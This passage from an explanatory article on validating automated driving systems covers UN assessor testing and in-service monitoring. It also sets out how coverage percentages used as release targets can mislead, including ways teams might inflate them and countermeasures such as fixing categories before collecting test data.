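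UN assessors may also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for the guidance under which assessors would choose scenarios based on the system's description, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The scenarios could lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. A coverage report that lists the thinly filled cells would be a good starting point.

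Monitoring in service can show that a claim is false, for example when a car records an excluded combination or fails in an unlisted condition. It is the only one of these activities that observes the finished vehicle in all the conditions it meets, but it can reveal a problem only after the vehicle is on the road with other people.

FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, makes a similar point about the rules as a whole in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It welcomes them but regards them as the start of a developing framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

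### Coverage as a target

Supporters of coverage figures can point to gaps that the calculation has exposed, such as the missing tunnels in the Cityscapes validation data. The calculation also forces a team to write down its assumptions about which conditions matter, so that others can review them. For example, Borg and colleagues published their categories and tests for SMIRK, so an outsider can find the nine missing pairs in a few minutes. If they had written only that the tests covered a representative range of pedestrians, nobody could have checked.

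The same example supports the critics, because "complete pair-wise testing" sounds like a mathematical guarantee and readers may accept it without checking the count. A precise percentage can give the same impression even when it is based on doubtful labels and an incomplete list.

Problems with coverage are more likely when a team has to reach a set figure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. A team at 92% coverage with a deadline could collect the missing images, but it could also raise the figure by adding a doubtful constraint, merging two difficult values, or setting a weight to zero. It could make these changes without being dishonest, since there is usually some argument for each.

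The team can also collect the easiest image that fits each cell. To fill (pedestrian, night), it might photograph a colleague in a light jacket under a street lamp ten metres away. The image is correctly labelled and fills the cell, but detecting this colleague is weak evidence that the network would detect a person in dark clothes on an unlit road. In the WM-Cov experiment, choosing events for coverage alone produced mostly useless events, even though no one was trying to cheat.

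These objections are strongest when the percentage is used as a condition for release or a measure of safety. They are much weaker when it is used to plan data collection, where a misleading figure wastes effort but does not put a vehicle on the road. In a safety case, the list of empty cells and the results for each class deserve more weight than the percentage, because a reviewer can dispute each cell or result individually.

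A team can make the coverage figure harder to manipulate by setting the categories, constraints and weights before it collects the final test data. These often need to change later, in which case the team can report coverage under both the old and new versions.

Under another proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, outside assessors could also vary the manufacturer's scenarios to check that its evidence is representative. They might change the starting conditions or the assumptions about the surroundings, then compare the results with the original ones. For the pedestrian under the street lamp, they would only need to repeat the test with the lamp off.
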